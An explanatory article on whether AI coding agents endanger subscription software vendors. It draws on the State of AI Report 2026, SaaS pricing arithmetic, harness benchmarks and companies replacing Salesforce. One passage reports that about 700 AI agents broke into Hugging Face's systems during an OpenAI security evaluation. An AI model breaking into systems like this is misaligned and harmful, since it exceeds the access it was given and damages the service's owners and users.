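# The threat from AI to software companies in the State of AI Report 2026

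## What is the State of AI Report, and how do software companies make money?

The *State of AI Report* by Nathan Benaich is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence, published as a slide deck. Benaich came to AI through a PhD in cancer research and computational biology and has invested in technology companies since 2013. He founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies built around AI. He wrote the 2018 to 2022 editions with Ian Hogarth and has been the sole author since.

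Air Street published the ninth edition, Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* (2026), on 8 October 2026. It has 244 slides on research, industry, politics and safety. The archive on Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* site lists 313 pages for the 2025 edition and 156 for the first. A first-person launch essay highlights the main stories, and a companion website regroups the slides under nine topics, with downloadable data. Park (2026), in *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026*, a summary for Korean programmers, notes that the website accompanies almost every figure with a warning about what it does not measure. Park also notes how much of the document is an investor's personal opinion. Figures and opinions often appear in neighbouring sentences, so it is worth checking which of them a given claim rests on.

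Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) page counts 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Last year's ten did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The nine new ones include a rule from Visa or Mastercard on who is liable when an AI system makes a purchase, and an AI system that halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers. The full text of the ninth is "AGI 2027", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. None of the nine is about what will happen to software companies, though the report came out in a year when their shares had fallen sharply and investors were asking whether AI would ruin them. The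 answer depends on how these companies make money.

### Expensive to write, cheap to copy

A software company spends heavily on a product before anyone buys it, and then almost nothing on each further copy. Most business software is now sold as software as a service (SaaS), which means the vendor runs the program on its own servers and customers pay a subscription to use it. The vendor fixes a bug or adds a feature once, and every customer gets the update.

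Salesforce, an American company founded in 1999, is a good example because it is large and sells mainly this way. Its customers use its software to keep track of the people they sell to, which is called customer relationship management, or CRM. Salesforce's *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2026), which covers the three months to 30 April 2026, shows revenue of $11.1 billion, about 95% of it from subscriptions and support. Delivering those subscriptions cost less than $2 billion. Salesforce spent another $1.6 billion on research and development and $3.8 billion on sales and marketing. Finding and keeping customers therefore cost more than twice as much as developing the product, which counts against the argument that cheaper programming must ruin software companies.

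Software companies usually charge per seat, which means a fee for each person who has an account. A salesperson who opens the program twice a month costs the customer as much as one who uses it all day. *Software Is Dead*, by the investment firm Activant Capital, traces "seat expansion", the sale of more accounts to existing customers, through most of the past two decades. Some vendors instead use usage-based pricing, which charges for each unit consumed, such as a request or a conversation. Others use outcome-based pricing, which charges for each finished result, such as a resolved customer query. Klaviyo, which sells marketing software mostly to retailers and had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2025, charges by the number of consumers its clients are in touch with. Klaviyo's *Annual Report* (2026) states that it does not sell by seat.

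Subscriptions also make income predictable. Customers commit for one or more years, and most renew because moving data and retraining staff is a nuisance. Salesforce's *FY26 Annual Report* (2026) reports $72.4 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned at the end of January 2026, compared with $41.5 billion of revenue in the preceding year. A customer who decides to drop a product may keep paying until the contract ends, and the loss won't appear in the vendor's accounts until then.

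### One vendor's year

Larch, a company invented for this example, sells property managers software for keeping records of tenants, leases and rents. Last year it had 200 customers with 50 seats each, at $1,000 per seat per year. Suppose, for simplicity, that every contract renews on 1 January and the price stays the same.

| | Seats | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's total | 10,000 | $10.0m |
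| Ten customers leave | −500 | −$0.5m |
| Some customers cut seats | −200 | −$0.2m |
| Other customers hire staff and add seats | +1,500 | +$1.5m |
| Last year's customers, this year | 10,800 | $10.8m |
| Twenty new customers sign up | +1,000 | +$1.0m |
| This year's total | 11,800 | $11.8m |

Net revenue retention is this year's revenue from last year's customers, as a percentage of what they paid last year. For Larch that is 10.8 divided by 10.0, or 108%. Customers who leave lower the figure, and new customers don't affect it. A figure above 100% means the company would grow even if it signed no new customers, and Larch got 8 of its 18 percentage points of growth this way. Real vendors have done better. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, reported 118% in a quarter that Activant Capital describes as its weakest on this measure.

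Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. Larch pays $2.36 million for servers and the people who answer customers' calls, which leaves $9.44 million, a gross margin of 80%. Salesforce had a gross margin of about 82% on subscriptions in the spring quarter and 77% overall. The overall figure is lower because professional services, such as helping customers set up the software, cost Salesforce more than it charged for them.

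Larch spends $2.4 million of its $9.44 million on developers, $4 million on sales and marketing, and $1.2 million on administration, which leaves an operating profit of $1.84 million for the year. If every customer cut a tenth of its seats, revenue would fall by $1.18 million. Growth is lucrative because the servers, developers and office cost little more when Larch adds seats, but they would also cost nearly as much after the cut, so most of the lost revenue would come out of profit. In the worst case, where Larch saves nothing, a 10% loss of seats would take away 64% of the profit.

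Investors commonly value such a company by its forward revenue multiple, which is its enterprise value divided by the revenue they expect over the next twelve months. Enterprise value is the total value of the company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. If Larch's shares are worth $90 million and it has $4 million in debt and $10 million in cash, its enterprise value is $84 million. If investors expect revenue of $14 million over the next twelve months, its multiple is 6.

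That multiple can change even when the business doesn't. Most of what a buyer of Larch's shares pays for comes after next year, from renewals the buyer hopes will continue for a decade or more. If investors doubt those later years and will pay only 4 times revenue, enterprise value drops to $56 million and the shares fall about 31%, even though every customer has renewed and next year's forecast hasn't changed. A fall in share prices is therefore evidence of what investors fear, and only later accounts can show whether customers have changed their behavior.

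AI companies constantly quote their run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this can be much higher than the year's actual revenue. If a start-up's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 million in January to $3 million in December, its run rate at the end of the year is $36 million, but it earned about $24 million. The two numbers would hardly differ for a company like Larch.

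### Systems of record, agents and inference

Larch's program is a system of record, meaning software that holds a company's authoritative data. If a tenant disputes a rent increase, the lease in Larch is the one that counts, and the accounts department, the lawyers and the repair crew all work from it. Salesforce similarly describes its own product as a "single source of customer truth". A program for drawing diagrams or trimming video holds no such data, so a customer can switch to another over a weekend.

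An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and other software to carry out tasks with several steps. A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when a program around it lets it search a database, fill in a form or send an email, shows it the result and prompts it for the next step until the task is done. According to Salesforce, Southwest Airlines' customer service agent resolves 20% of about 20 million requests a year without human help. How well an agent works depends a good deal on the surrounding program. In an experiment that Benaich cites, the same model solved 52.5% of 100 programming tasks in one set-up and 65.5% after researchers changed its tools, its background information and the feedback it received.

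Coding agents are AI agents that write, test and change software. One small example in Benaich's launch essay is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its agent edits the code that trains a small AI model, runs a five-minute experiment to see whether the change helped, and keeps the change if it did. It repeats this all night on a single graphics processor. The same loop produces business software if the agent instead tests whether, for example, a rent calculator gives the right answer.

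All this runs on inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce output, and it uses computing power each time. In ordinary SaaS, each use costs the vendor very little. Larch spends a negligible amount when a property manager opens a lease, but when an agent reads that lease and drafts a letter about it, somebody pays for every step, and Benaich points out that agents call their models repeatedly as they work. *AI and the Future of Software*, by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), advises vendors to expect gross margins of only 50% to 60% on their AI business in the short term. At 55%, a million dollars of AI sales would leave Larch $550,000 to cover its other costs, compared with $800,000 from a million dollars of seats.

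### Three ways to lose the customer's money

The technology news site The Information counted 27 software companies that named AI agents as a competitive risk in securities filings in early 2026, up from seven in the same period a year earlier, according to Deep News' *Executives Downplay AI Agent Threats While Corporate Filings Reveal Contradictory Concerns*. Companies have reason to list a risk even if they think it unlikely, because doing so gives managers some legal protection if it comes true, and the count doesn't show whether any customers have left. The filings are useful mainly because they describe how the harm would happen. Activant Capital sorts the dangers into four groups (pricing, customers building software instead of buying it, competition, and agents that come between vendor and user), but from the vendor's side the harm can happen in three ways.

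Customers might build their own software. HubSpot, which sells CRM software, told shareholders in February 2026 that customers could use AI to make such tools themselves, according to Deep News. A property manager with a coding agent and an employee willing to spend the time might build its own software for managing leases. Larch's table would show this as customers leaving or new ones never signing, and Larch would lose the whole subscription at once.

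Customers might keep the software but need fewer seats. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped*, by the consultancy Bain, gives the example of a customer that would have bought 500 seats but instead buys 450 and lets an agent do the rest of the work. A company might also stop hiring because its staff get more done with AI, in which case the line in the table for added seats shrinks even though nobody has cancelled anything. Either way, net revenue retention falls while the number of customers holds steady.

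Or their money might go to other suppliers, both AI-native companies, whose products were built around AI models from the start, and the developers of the models themselves. Adobe, an established vendor (one whose main products predate AI agents), reported growing competition from both generative AI and agent providers in its January filing, according to Deep News. A vendor can lose money even to a product that doesn't do the same job. Suppose a property manager's staff put their questions to an agent, which looks up the leases in Larch and writes the letters. The staff rarely open Larch, though it still holds the data, and the agent's supplier is the one in a position to charge for the work.

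## What does the report say about the software industry?

Benaich says very little about any of these dangers. None of the nine topics on the companion website is about established software companies. The closest is "AI business". Park's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* copies its one-line summary, "AI inference is becoming a vast business." The main figure beside it shows how quickly inference is getting cheaper. That matters to anyone who sells or uses AI, but it doesn't show whether customers still want to pay for Salesforce.

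The essay that launched the report, Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), names its main stories in its subtitle: AI that builds AI, physical AI (largely robots), booming inference and growing cyber risks. The fall in software shares isn't among them. The report contains evidence about coding agents and several opinions about where they will lead, but readers have to work out what these mean for a company like Larch.

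### Evidence and opinion on coding agents

These are the claims in the essay that bear most on software vendors.

| Claim | Basis | Possible meaning for a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| One model solved more programming tasks with better tools, information and feedback | Controlled experiment | Agents can improve without a better model |
| Use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is growing fastest among people who aren't programmers | OpenAI's study of its own product | More customers could try to build their own software |
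| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured work on developing models in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's internal index | AI developers may improve their products faster |
| People who get little out of AI mostly don't know how to use it or set it up | Benaich's opinion | Many customers would struggle to replace their vendor |
| Many of today's weaknesses will disappear as models and the programs around them improve | Benaich's expectation | That protection might not last |

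OpenAI and Anthropic sell the products their figures describe. The figures may well be right, but a company is more likely to publicize a study that shows its product spreading than one that shows customers giving up on it. Benaich also notes in his caption on the Codex chart that the growth among non-programmers began "from small starting points".

The new users of coding agents include people in legal, sales, recruiting and marketing departments, the kind of employees software vendors sell seats for. A salesperson might use an agent to build a small tool instead of asking for another subscription, or to do work that used to require opening the vendor's program. Benaich draws neither conclusion. He calls helping such people use agents "a much larger opportunity" than the name "coding agent" suggests. Established vendors could pursue it too, since they already have the customers and some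 of them sell agents.

Anthropic's figure is weaker evidence about business software, because it describes work on AI models. Researchers still set Claude's tasks and supervise the work, and Benaich notes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without people in charge. Research on models also provides faster, clearer feedback than most office software does. Karpathy's agent can tell within five minutes whether a change helped from the small model's score. A new screen in Larch might pass every automatic test and still annoy property managers, and the developers would find out only when customers complained.

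Benaich calls the gap between people who get a lot from AI and people who get little a "human skill issue", and wants a walk-in help desk for AI, like the Genius Bar in Apple's shops. If he is right, vendors benefit for now, because most property managers won't replace Larch until their staff can get more out of the tools they would need. But he doesn't measure skill. The experiment in the table supports only half of his point, that the set-up matters, and researchers, not office workers, changed the set-up. A vendor could do the same for its customers by selling them an agent that already has the right tools and information. The customers would then need less skill and have a reason to keep paying the vendor.

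He expects weaknesses to be "learned away", which suggests more trouble for vendors later on, but he gives no date. His own experience of Anthropic's recent models has been uneven. He found Opus 4.6 good, Opus 5 a step back and Opus 5.5 good again. A property manager that relied on Opus to maintain a home-made lease program might have got worse repairs and new features with Opus 5, though the existing program wouldn't have got worse.

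### Scores, suppliers and a break-in

Park notes a warning on the report's website, particularly relevant to software, that a partial score on a test is different from the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent renews a lease in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). About two in five renewals would contain a mistake, and a person would have to find which ones. An agent could therefore do well on a test that gives credit for each step and still not allow the customer to cut many seats.

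The report is also relevant to whom software vendors will have to pay for AI. Benaich describes a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to build the most advanced AI. Park reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both score 53. The best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scores 46. A vendor that wants the strongest model for its agent has only a few possible suppliers, and they may also sell agents to its customers. If a weaker model is good enough for reading leases, the vendor can run a downloadable one itself and is less exposed to its suppliers' prices.

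One software company, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, appears in the report as the target of an attack. About 700 AI agents joined the attack during an internal security evaluation at OpenAI and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Benaich treats this as a safety matter. It also gives customers a reason to hesitate before letting an agent work in the system that holds their accounts or tenancy records, which could slow software companies' loss of paid user seats. The report contains no estimate of how many customers have held back for that reason.

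### What Air Street published before the report

Benaich's firm had been much more dramatic in February, when its newsletter, Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), ran the headline "Software stocks crater as agentic AI rewrites the playbook." Share prices did fall, but the fall alone can't confirm the headline's explanation for it.

By the time the report came out in October, the subject was no longer among the main stories. Benaich doesn't say why. Software shares had recovered considerably since the spring, and AI changes quickly, so after eight months the story may have seemed old. The newsletter's headline is not necessarily a finding of the report.

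The 2025 edition included more about business. Air Street Capital's summary of that edition states that more companies were paying for AI tools, their contracts were growing, and the leading AI companies were increasing revenue quickly. Some of the evidence came from Ramp, which provides company payment cards and can see what its customers buy. Some came from a comparison of company growth by Standard Metrics, which collects financial data on start-ups.

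Air Street warns that the comparison covered selected groups of companies and reported upper-quartile results, the level that only the best quarter of each group reached or beat. It couldn't show what would happen if a given company adopted AI, because the fast growers might have differed from the others in many ways. Fast growth at an AI company also doesn't show that an established vendor lost anything. A start-up that sells an agent to property managers might take money from Larch, but it might also win customers who had kept their leases on paper.

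### The predictions and their record

Two of the nine predictions for 2027 could affect software companies indirectly. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate after a month of work for customers. Suppose an agent gets 20% of a property manager's new kinds of query wrong when it starts, and 10% after a month. If the property manager then switched to another supplier's agent, the new agent might start at 20%. If the prediction comes true, customers could become as reluctant to change agents as they already are to change vendors, even when another company's system of record holds the data.

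The other is the Visa or Mastercard rule on purchases by AI systems. It would affect shops first, but companies also buy software by card, especially cheap subscriptions. An agent allowed to buy a subscription could presumably be allowed to cancel one too, and comparing rival products every year is less of a nuisance when an agent does it.

"AGI 2027" would affect software companies more than anything else on the list, but it comes with no test of what would count, so Benaich will have to decide when he grades it.

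The table combines an audit of Benaich's first 59 predictions, published on his website, with last year's ten. The last column counts a partly right prediction as half a hit.

| Editions | Graded | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Fully right | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

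Last year's result was poor by his own standard. If the predictions were independent, a forecaster who is fully right 53% of the time would get two or fewer out of ten fully right only about 4% of the time. He may have been unlucky or made harder predictions, but ten predictions are too few to tell. Comparing years is also difficult because a bold prediction that comes true is worth more than a safe one, but both count the same.

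The record is also a poor guide to his judgment on software companies, because the predictions he highlights are about other things. In the launch essay, he says he correctly predicted that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, that transformers (the design behind most language models) would spread beyond language, and that an openly available model would outperform OpenAI's o1. The website has essays on predictions about scientific discovery, data centers, films, Chinese models and American regulation, among other subjects. The essay closest to software is about agents that shop for people, and the test is whether they account for 5% of online sales.

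One of Benaich's failed predictions was that Apple would succeed with AI that runs on the device itself. Apple ended up with a deal for Google's Gemini worth $1 billion a year, and the website sums up the mistake as "right trend, wrong protagonist". An investor could easily make the same mistake about software by being right that companies will spend heavily on agents but wrong about whether Salesforce, OpenAI or a start-up gets the money.

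### What Benaich stands to gain

Benaich invests in companies that could profit if established vendors lose customers. According to his website, Air Street invests $500,000 to $10 million at a time in AI companies in the United States and Europe, in fields that include developer tools and vertical software (software for a single industry). Larch sells vertical software, so an AI-native rival to Larch is the kind of company Air Street might back. Venture capital funds also tend to make most of their money from a few investments that grow enormously, so their managers have a reason to hope for upheaval.

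His interests are mixed, though. A start-up that sells AI software to property managers also needs customers who would rather buy software than build it. If coding agents became so good that every customer could write its own programs, the start-up would be in as much trouble as Larch. Air Street would gain most if customers left their old vendors and bought from new ones.

Benaich discloses some of his investments in the launch essay, where he names four (Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey) alongside his view that robotics is about to make a leap. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of last year's edition by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them. He makes so few claims about established software companies that there is little for his interests to distort. His investments give more reason for caution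 about his enthusiasm for agents, since wider use of agents would help many of the companies he backs.

Few resources seem to have gone into checking the report. Air Street Capital advertised a job of about 30 days between July and September 2026, paying up to $3,000, to research developments, make charts and slides, check facts, coordinate peer review and help with publication. Other people may have helped, but one person doing all this would have had to complete about eight slides a day. Important figures are therefore worth tracing to their original source, particularly when an AI company supplied them.

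### Talk of doomsday is older than the report

The idea of a software apocalypse was already familiar when Benaich published. On 10 June, four months before the report came out, the Taiwanese technology site TechNews 科技新報 ran *SaaS 末日說不攻自破？* (2026), whose title asks whether the "SaaS doomsday" theory has collapsed by itself. The article reports that well-known figures in the industry considered the theory a thing of the past. Its main source is Orlando Bravo, founder of the private equity firm Thoma Bravo. He has an interest in software companies being worth more, since his firm buys them.

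The phrase "digital deflation", meaning that software loses value as it becomes cheaper to write, was still in use after the report. On 20 October, *數位通縮是什麼？* (李, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese magazine BusinessNext, described vendors' fear of it. Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z and other investors expect there to be more software than ever, with the value moving to data, licenses and physical resources. On that view, Larch's lease records would be worth more than its code.

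In November the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) wrote that the market had given the fall in share prices early in the year the English nickname "SaaSpocalypse". Its article, *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026), describes the industry as splitting like the two arms of a K, with vendors that have real business processes, data and industry knowledge rising and those that depend on simple features and seat counts declining. 虎嗅网 accepts that coding agents make it cheaper to replace a product that only puts a few forms and approval buttons on a web page, but argues that companies have never bought software just for the screens.

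The claims in these articles about the fate of software companies are much more definite than any in the report's main findings. Benaich doesn't use "doomsday" or "apocalypse" in the headings of his nine topics.

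## Can customers now build their own software instead of buying it?

Many customers can now build a first version. Small companies have used coding agents to replace programs they rented for $40,000 a year or more, sometimes within a few months. Whether they save money overall depends mostly on how much work it takes in the following years to fix the program, change it and keep it connected to their other systems.

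### How a coding agent works

Suppose a property manager has its own lease program, which charges tenants for a full month even if they move in halfway through. An employee asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent would typically work like this:

1. It reads the request and searches the code for the part that calculates rent.
2. It edits that part so that new tenants pay by the day.
3. It runs the program's tests, which are small checks with known answers. In one of them, a tenant with a monthly rent of $1,400 moves in on 15 February and should get a bill for $700.
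4. The test fails, and the error message shows a bill for $653. The new code divides the rent by 30, but February has 28 days.
5. The agent reads the message, corrects the code and runs the tests again. It repeats this until they all pass or it reaches a limit on steps or cost.

Programmers call the program around the language model a harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how a harness controls what the model sees, runs its commands, checks its output and determines when to retry or stop. The model retains nothing from one step to the next unless the harness includes it again in the input. If the harness leaves out an error message, for example, the model might repeat the mistake that caused it.

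The agent also can't catch many errors that the tests don't cover. If no test covers tenants who move out halfway through a month, the agent could get their bills wrong and still report success.

### How much the harness matters

In the experiment on set-ups that Benaich cites, Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 real problems from public Python projects. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the original set had 2,294 tasks, and the Verified version leaves out those with ambiguous instructions or broken tests. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works.

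The researchers put three models in three harnesses and ran each combination twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal harness didn't condense the task's growing history, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved harness condensed the history and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked every step, watched for repeated actions and could go back to an earlier state when something went wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

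| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Benaich quotes the result for GLM-5.1, which improved by 13 percentage points, while the other two models improved by 8.5. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness can matter more than the model. But they chose three models with similar scores on a public ranking, so the choice of model was unlikely to matter much.

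Later experiments found that the harness had a smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three newer models on 642 tasks in three harnesses, including a very simple one whose only tool was for typing commands. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, while differences between models explained 2.7% and differences between harnesses 0.3%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses across seven models and found that none was best on average. Switching harnesses usually changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. Newer models may need less help than GLM-5.1 did, or the minimal harness in the earlier experiment may have been unusually poor.

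A property manager could still pay twice as much for the same repairs, depending on the harness. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

Success rates have also risen since the models in Benaich's example came out. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. When users edited the code too, its score fell by 1.8 points, compared with 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B, an older open model. The test with user edits is closer to office work, where an employee might change a form while the agent is still working on it.

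### People who aren't programmers

Benaich also cites OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) as evidence that coding agents are spreading beyond developers. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using OpenAI's agent, Codex, grew 189-fold in organizations, 137-fold among individuals and 12-fold within OpenAI. These figures don't show how common such users are, since growth from 10 users to 1,890 would also be 189-fold.

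They also don't show how many of these people build software. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, which is a lot for people with other jobs. But in finance, marketing and operations, the largest category was ordinary knowledge work. OpenAI's staff also have easy access to Codex and can ask its developers for help, which a property manager's accounts department can't do.

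About 26% of individual users in OpenAI's sample had given Codex at least one task that an AI model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them.

Expertise still seems to help. *The State of AI and Software Engineering* (Aslanyan, 2026) summarizes an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 agent sessions, in which the same model succeeded roughly twice as often for experts as for novices. This gives some support to Benaich's "human skill issue". Aslanyan also describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which saved code changes rose 180% but software releases rose only 30%, which suggests that a company can produce far more code without a similar increase in finished programs.

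### The build-or-buy calculation

A company that builds its own program pays once to build it and then pays every year to keep it working. It stops paying the vendor's license fee. The time it takes to recover the building cost is

**break-even time in years = build cost ÷ (yearly license − yearly upkeep)**

Take a company that pays $200,000 a year for a program. The costs below are invented for illustration.

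| | Build cost | Yearly upkeep | Yearly saving | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers build by hand | $900,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | 18 years |
| Agents cut the cost of building | $150,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | 3 years |
| Agents also cut the cost of upkeep | $150,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | 1.25 years |

Few companies would wait 18 years, but many might accept three. Lower building costs therefore make the idea worth considering, but whether it's a good one then depends on upkeep. In the second row, eliminating the $150,000 building cost would save that amount once, while cutting upkeep to $80,000 would save $700,000 over ten years.

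Underestimating upkeep also delays break-even more than underestimating the cost of building. If building costs 20% more than planned, the break-even time in the second row rises from 3 years to 3.6. If upkeep costs 20% more, it rises to 7.5 years, because the yearly saving shrinks from $50,000 to $20,000. If upkeep reaches $200,000 a year, there is no saving, so the company never recovers what it spent on building, even if an agent wrote the first version cheaply.

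The formula leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that the vendor's price stays the same, but a vendor might offer a discount. Cutting the license by 15%, to $170,000, would lengthen the wait in the second row to 7.5 years, probably enough to keep the customer. The vendor would then lose $30,000 a year even though the customer never built a replacement.

### What Fivetran paid

Fivetran, which sells software for moving data between systems, has published unusually detailed costs. It used to pay Atlassian $65,000 a year for a status page, a web page that shows customers whether a service is working. The price was high because Atlassian charged for each of the about 26,000 people who received notifications. Cornelißen (2026) goes through Fivetran's estimates in *Selbst bauen statt lizenzieren*, a German guide to building software instead of licensing it.

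Two developers built a replacement in about four months, with agents doing much of the programming. The work took about 1,050 hours and cost about $109,500, including labor at an assumed $100 an hour and at most $4,500 for tokens. The agents' first version took only 162 hours. Preparing it for real use took another 587 hours, which covered a proper login, a database, bug fixes and weeks of running it alongside the old page.

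Fivetran expects upkeep to cost between $12,400 and $25,000 a year, so the formula gives a break-even time of 2.1 to 2.7 years. The true cost may be higher, because the estimate leaves out managers, designers and testers, or lower, if the developers did other work while the agents ran.

The same upkeep would make many cheaper products not worth replacing. Asana, which sells software for organizing projects, charges about $15,000 a year for 50 people on its larger package. With upkeep of $12,400, a replacement would save less than $3,000 a year. An average customer of Larch, the invented vendor of lease software, pays $50,000 and would need 2.9 to 4.4 years to recover costs equal to Fivetran's, though lease software would probably cost more to build than a status page.

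Fivetran's annual upkeep is 11% to 23% of what it spent on building. If that were typical, a $150,000 program would need only $17,000 to $34,000 of upkeep a year, much less than the table assumes, and would recover its cost in under a year if it replaced a $200,000 license. That share might be too low for software that holds leases or customer records, because more people change the data and mistakes cost more.

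### Keeping the program working

*What you can't vibe code* (2026) puts maintenance at 60% to 90% of a program's lifetime cost. (To "vibe code" is to have an AI write a program from plain-language requests, often without reading the code.) If that range still holds, getting the first version free from an AI agent would leave the owner paying most of the usual lifetime cost.

Agents can also maintain software, but they are much worse at a long series of changes than at a single repair. *ProductWebBench* (2026) tested 13 models on successive changes to websites. Only 198 of 8,737 runs, about 2%, completed every stage without breaking something. This is a strict standard, because one failure at any stage fails the whole run. The models did worst on changes that had to match conventions in the existing code. For example, if every screen in a lease program rounds rents to the nearest dollar, a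 new screen should too, even if nobody mentions it.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 58 chains of requests, with the requests in each chain building on the same code. The model GLM-5.3-Flash completed 32 chains in a simple harness, and in 15 chains it broke tests that protected existing features. None of the three other harnesses raised any model's success rate. The agents in these experiments worked without a programmer to catch their mistakes. A company that employs one should do better, but it has to count the programmer's time as upkeep.

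Some of the work is caused by changes to other software. A customer database may have to exchange data with billing, marketing and accounting software, and each supplier can change how its system accepts data. SaaStr, a site for people who run and invest in software companies, argues that customers pay Salesforce and HubSpot largely to keep such connections working. A company that builds its own program has to notice when a connection fails. The failure might produce no error message and leave a sales forecast wrong for a week before anyone notices.

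Customers who build their own software also become responsible for its security. Bigin's *Vibe coded CRM vs SaaS CRM software* explains that Replit, a service for building and running programs with AI, protects its platform and backs up published code. The builder must decide how people log in and what each can see, and comply with any regulations. A lease program could calculate every rent correctly and still let one tenant read another's lease. Bigin sells software for managing customers, so it has an interest in discouraging people from building their own, but that doesn't change how Replit divides responsibility.

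### Companies that have left their vendors

Greenleaf Management, an Atlanta property manager with about 55 employees, replaced Salesforce with a program it built using Replit and Anthropic's Claude Code. The company saves around $100,000 a year and spends about $300 a month maintaining the program, according to The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce*.

李's longer account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, adds that Greenleaf also left Entrata and Yardi, which sell real estate software. Larch would have more reason to worry about those departures than about Greenleaf leaving Salesforce. Greenleaf had paid a full-time employee and an outside consultant to manage its Salesforce account. Bought software can need a lot of upkeep too, and a fair comparison adds that cost to the license.

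Other small companies report similar savings. Hank AI, a medical software company with 24 full-time employees, didn't renew a $40,000 Salesforce contract and expects its replacement to cost about $500 a year. Atonom, with 45 employees, gave up a contract of the same size and expects to pay $1,200. The Seattle Seawolves rugby team had four engineers spend four months replacing Salesforce and its ticketing software, and cut its software spending by about $100,000. If each engineer cost $10,000 a month, the work would have cost $160,000, which the team would need more than a year and a half to recover.

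The tiny running costs probably leave out employees' time. If an engineer at Hank AI earns $120,000 and spends one day a month on the program, that adds about $6,000 a year. The company would still spend far less than it would on a $40,000 contract.

These companies had often used only a small part of the software they paid for. David Codrea of Greenleaf told reporters that his company used Salesforce this way, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce's products. The site also reports that Oplign, which makes a tool for tracking job applications, left HubSpot without having to write a new program. It switched to free open-source software with about 90% of the features, at less than 5% of the monthly cost.

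Curative, a health insurer in Texas, cancelled a $600,000-a-year Salesforce contract after building its own program in two months, according to *So You Vibecoded Salesforce. Now What?* (Rowand, 2026). This is the largest completed replacement with a published price. Rowand had expected health insurers to be among the last to try this, because they have to protect medical information and satisfy auditors. Curative still has those duties, and its program has not yet had a serious audit. In *Why Vibe-Coded CRMs Are Not the End of Salesforce* (Martin), Curative's chief executive, Fred Turner, called maintenance "definitely one of the most challenging pieces" but thought it worthwhile for most businesses of a reasonable size.

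Leaving an existing service can take a lot of preparation. Twill, a hiring marketplace, had outgrown Bubble and Airtable, services that let people build programs without writing code. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) describes how Twill's data had become disorganized, with each service writing to the other's records. Twill's only full-time engineer spent until April cleaning up the data enough to keep the business running during the move. An AI agent could have written new screens much sooner, but they would have shown the same disorganized data.

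At least one company that built its own software has gone back to buying it. In March 2026, an employee of an unnamed start-up, who led quality testing and wasn't a developer, built a replacement for Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and his colleagues stopped using the commercial products. By late July they had returned to Linear, a competitor of Jira, because maintaining their own tool took too much time from their real work. *What you can't vibe code* reproduces two social media posts about it by the sister of someone at the company. The source is weak, but the reason is plausible, and companies have less incentive to publicize failed replacements than successful ones.

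### Large companies

Per-seat pricing should give big customers the strongest reason to build. A company with 200 seats pays Larch four times as much as one with 50, but writing a lease program for it wouldn't cost four times as much. But most of the companies known to have left so far are small. Large companies usually have more connections to maintain, more rules to follow and more employees who depend on the old program.

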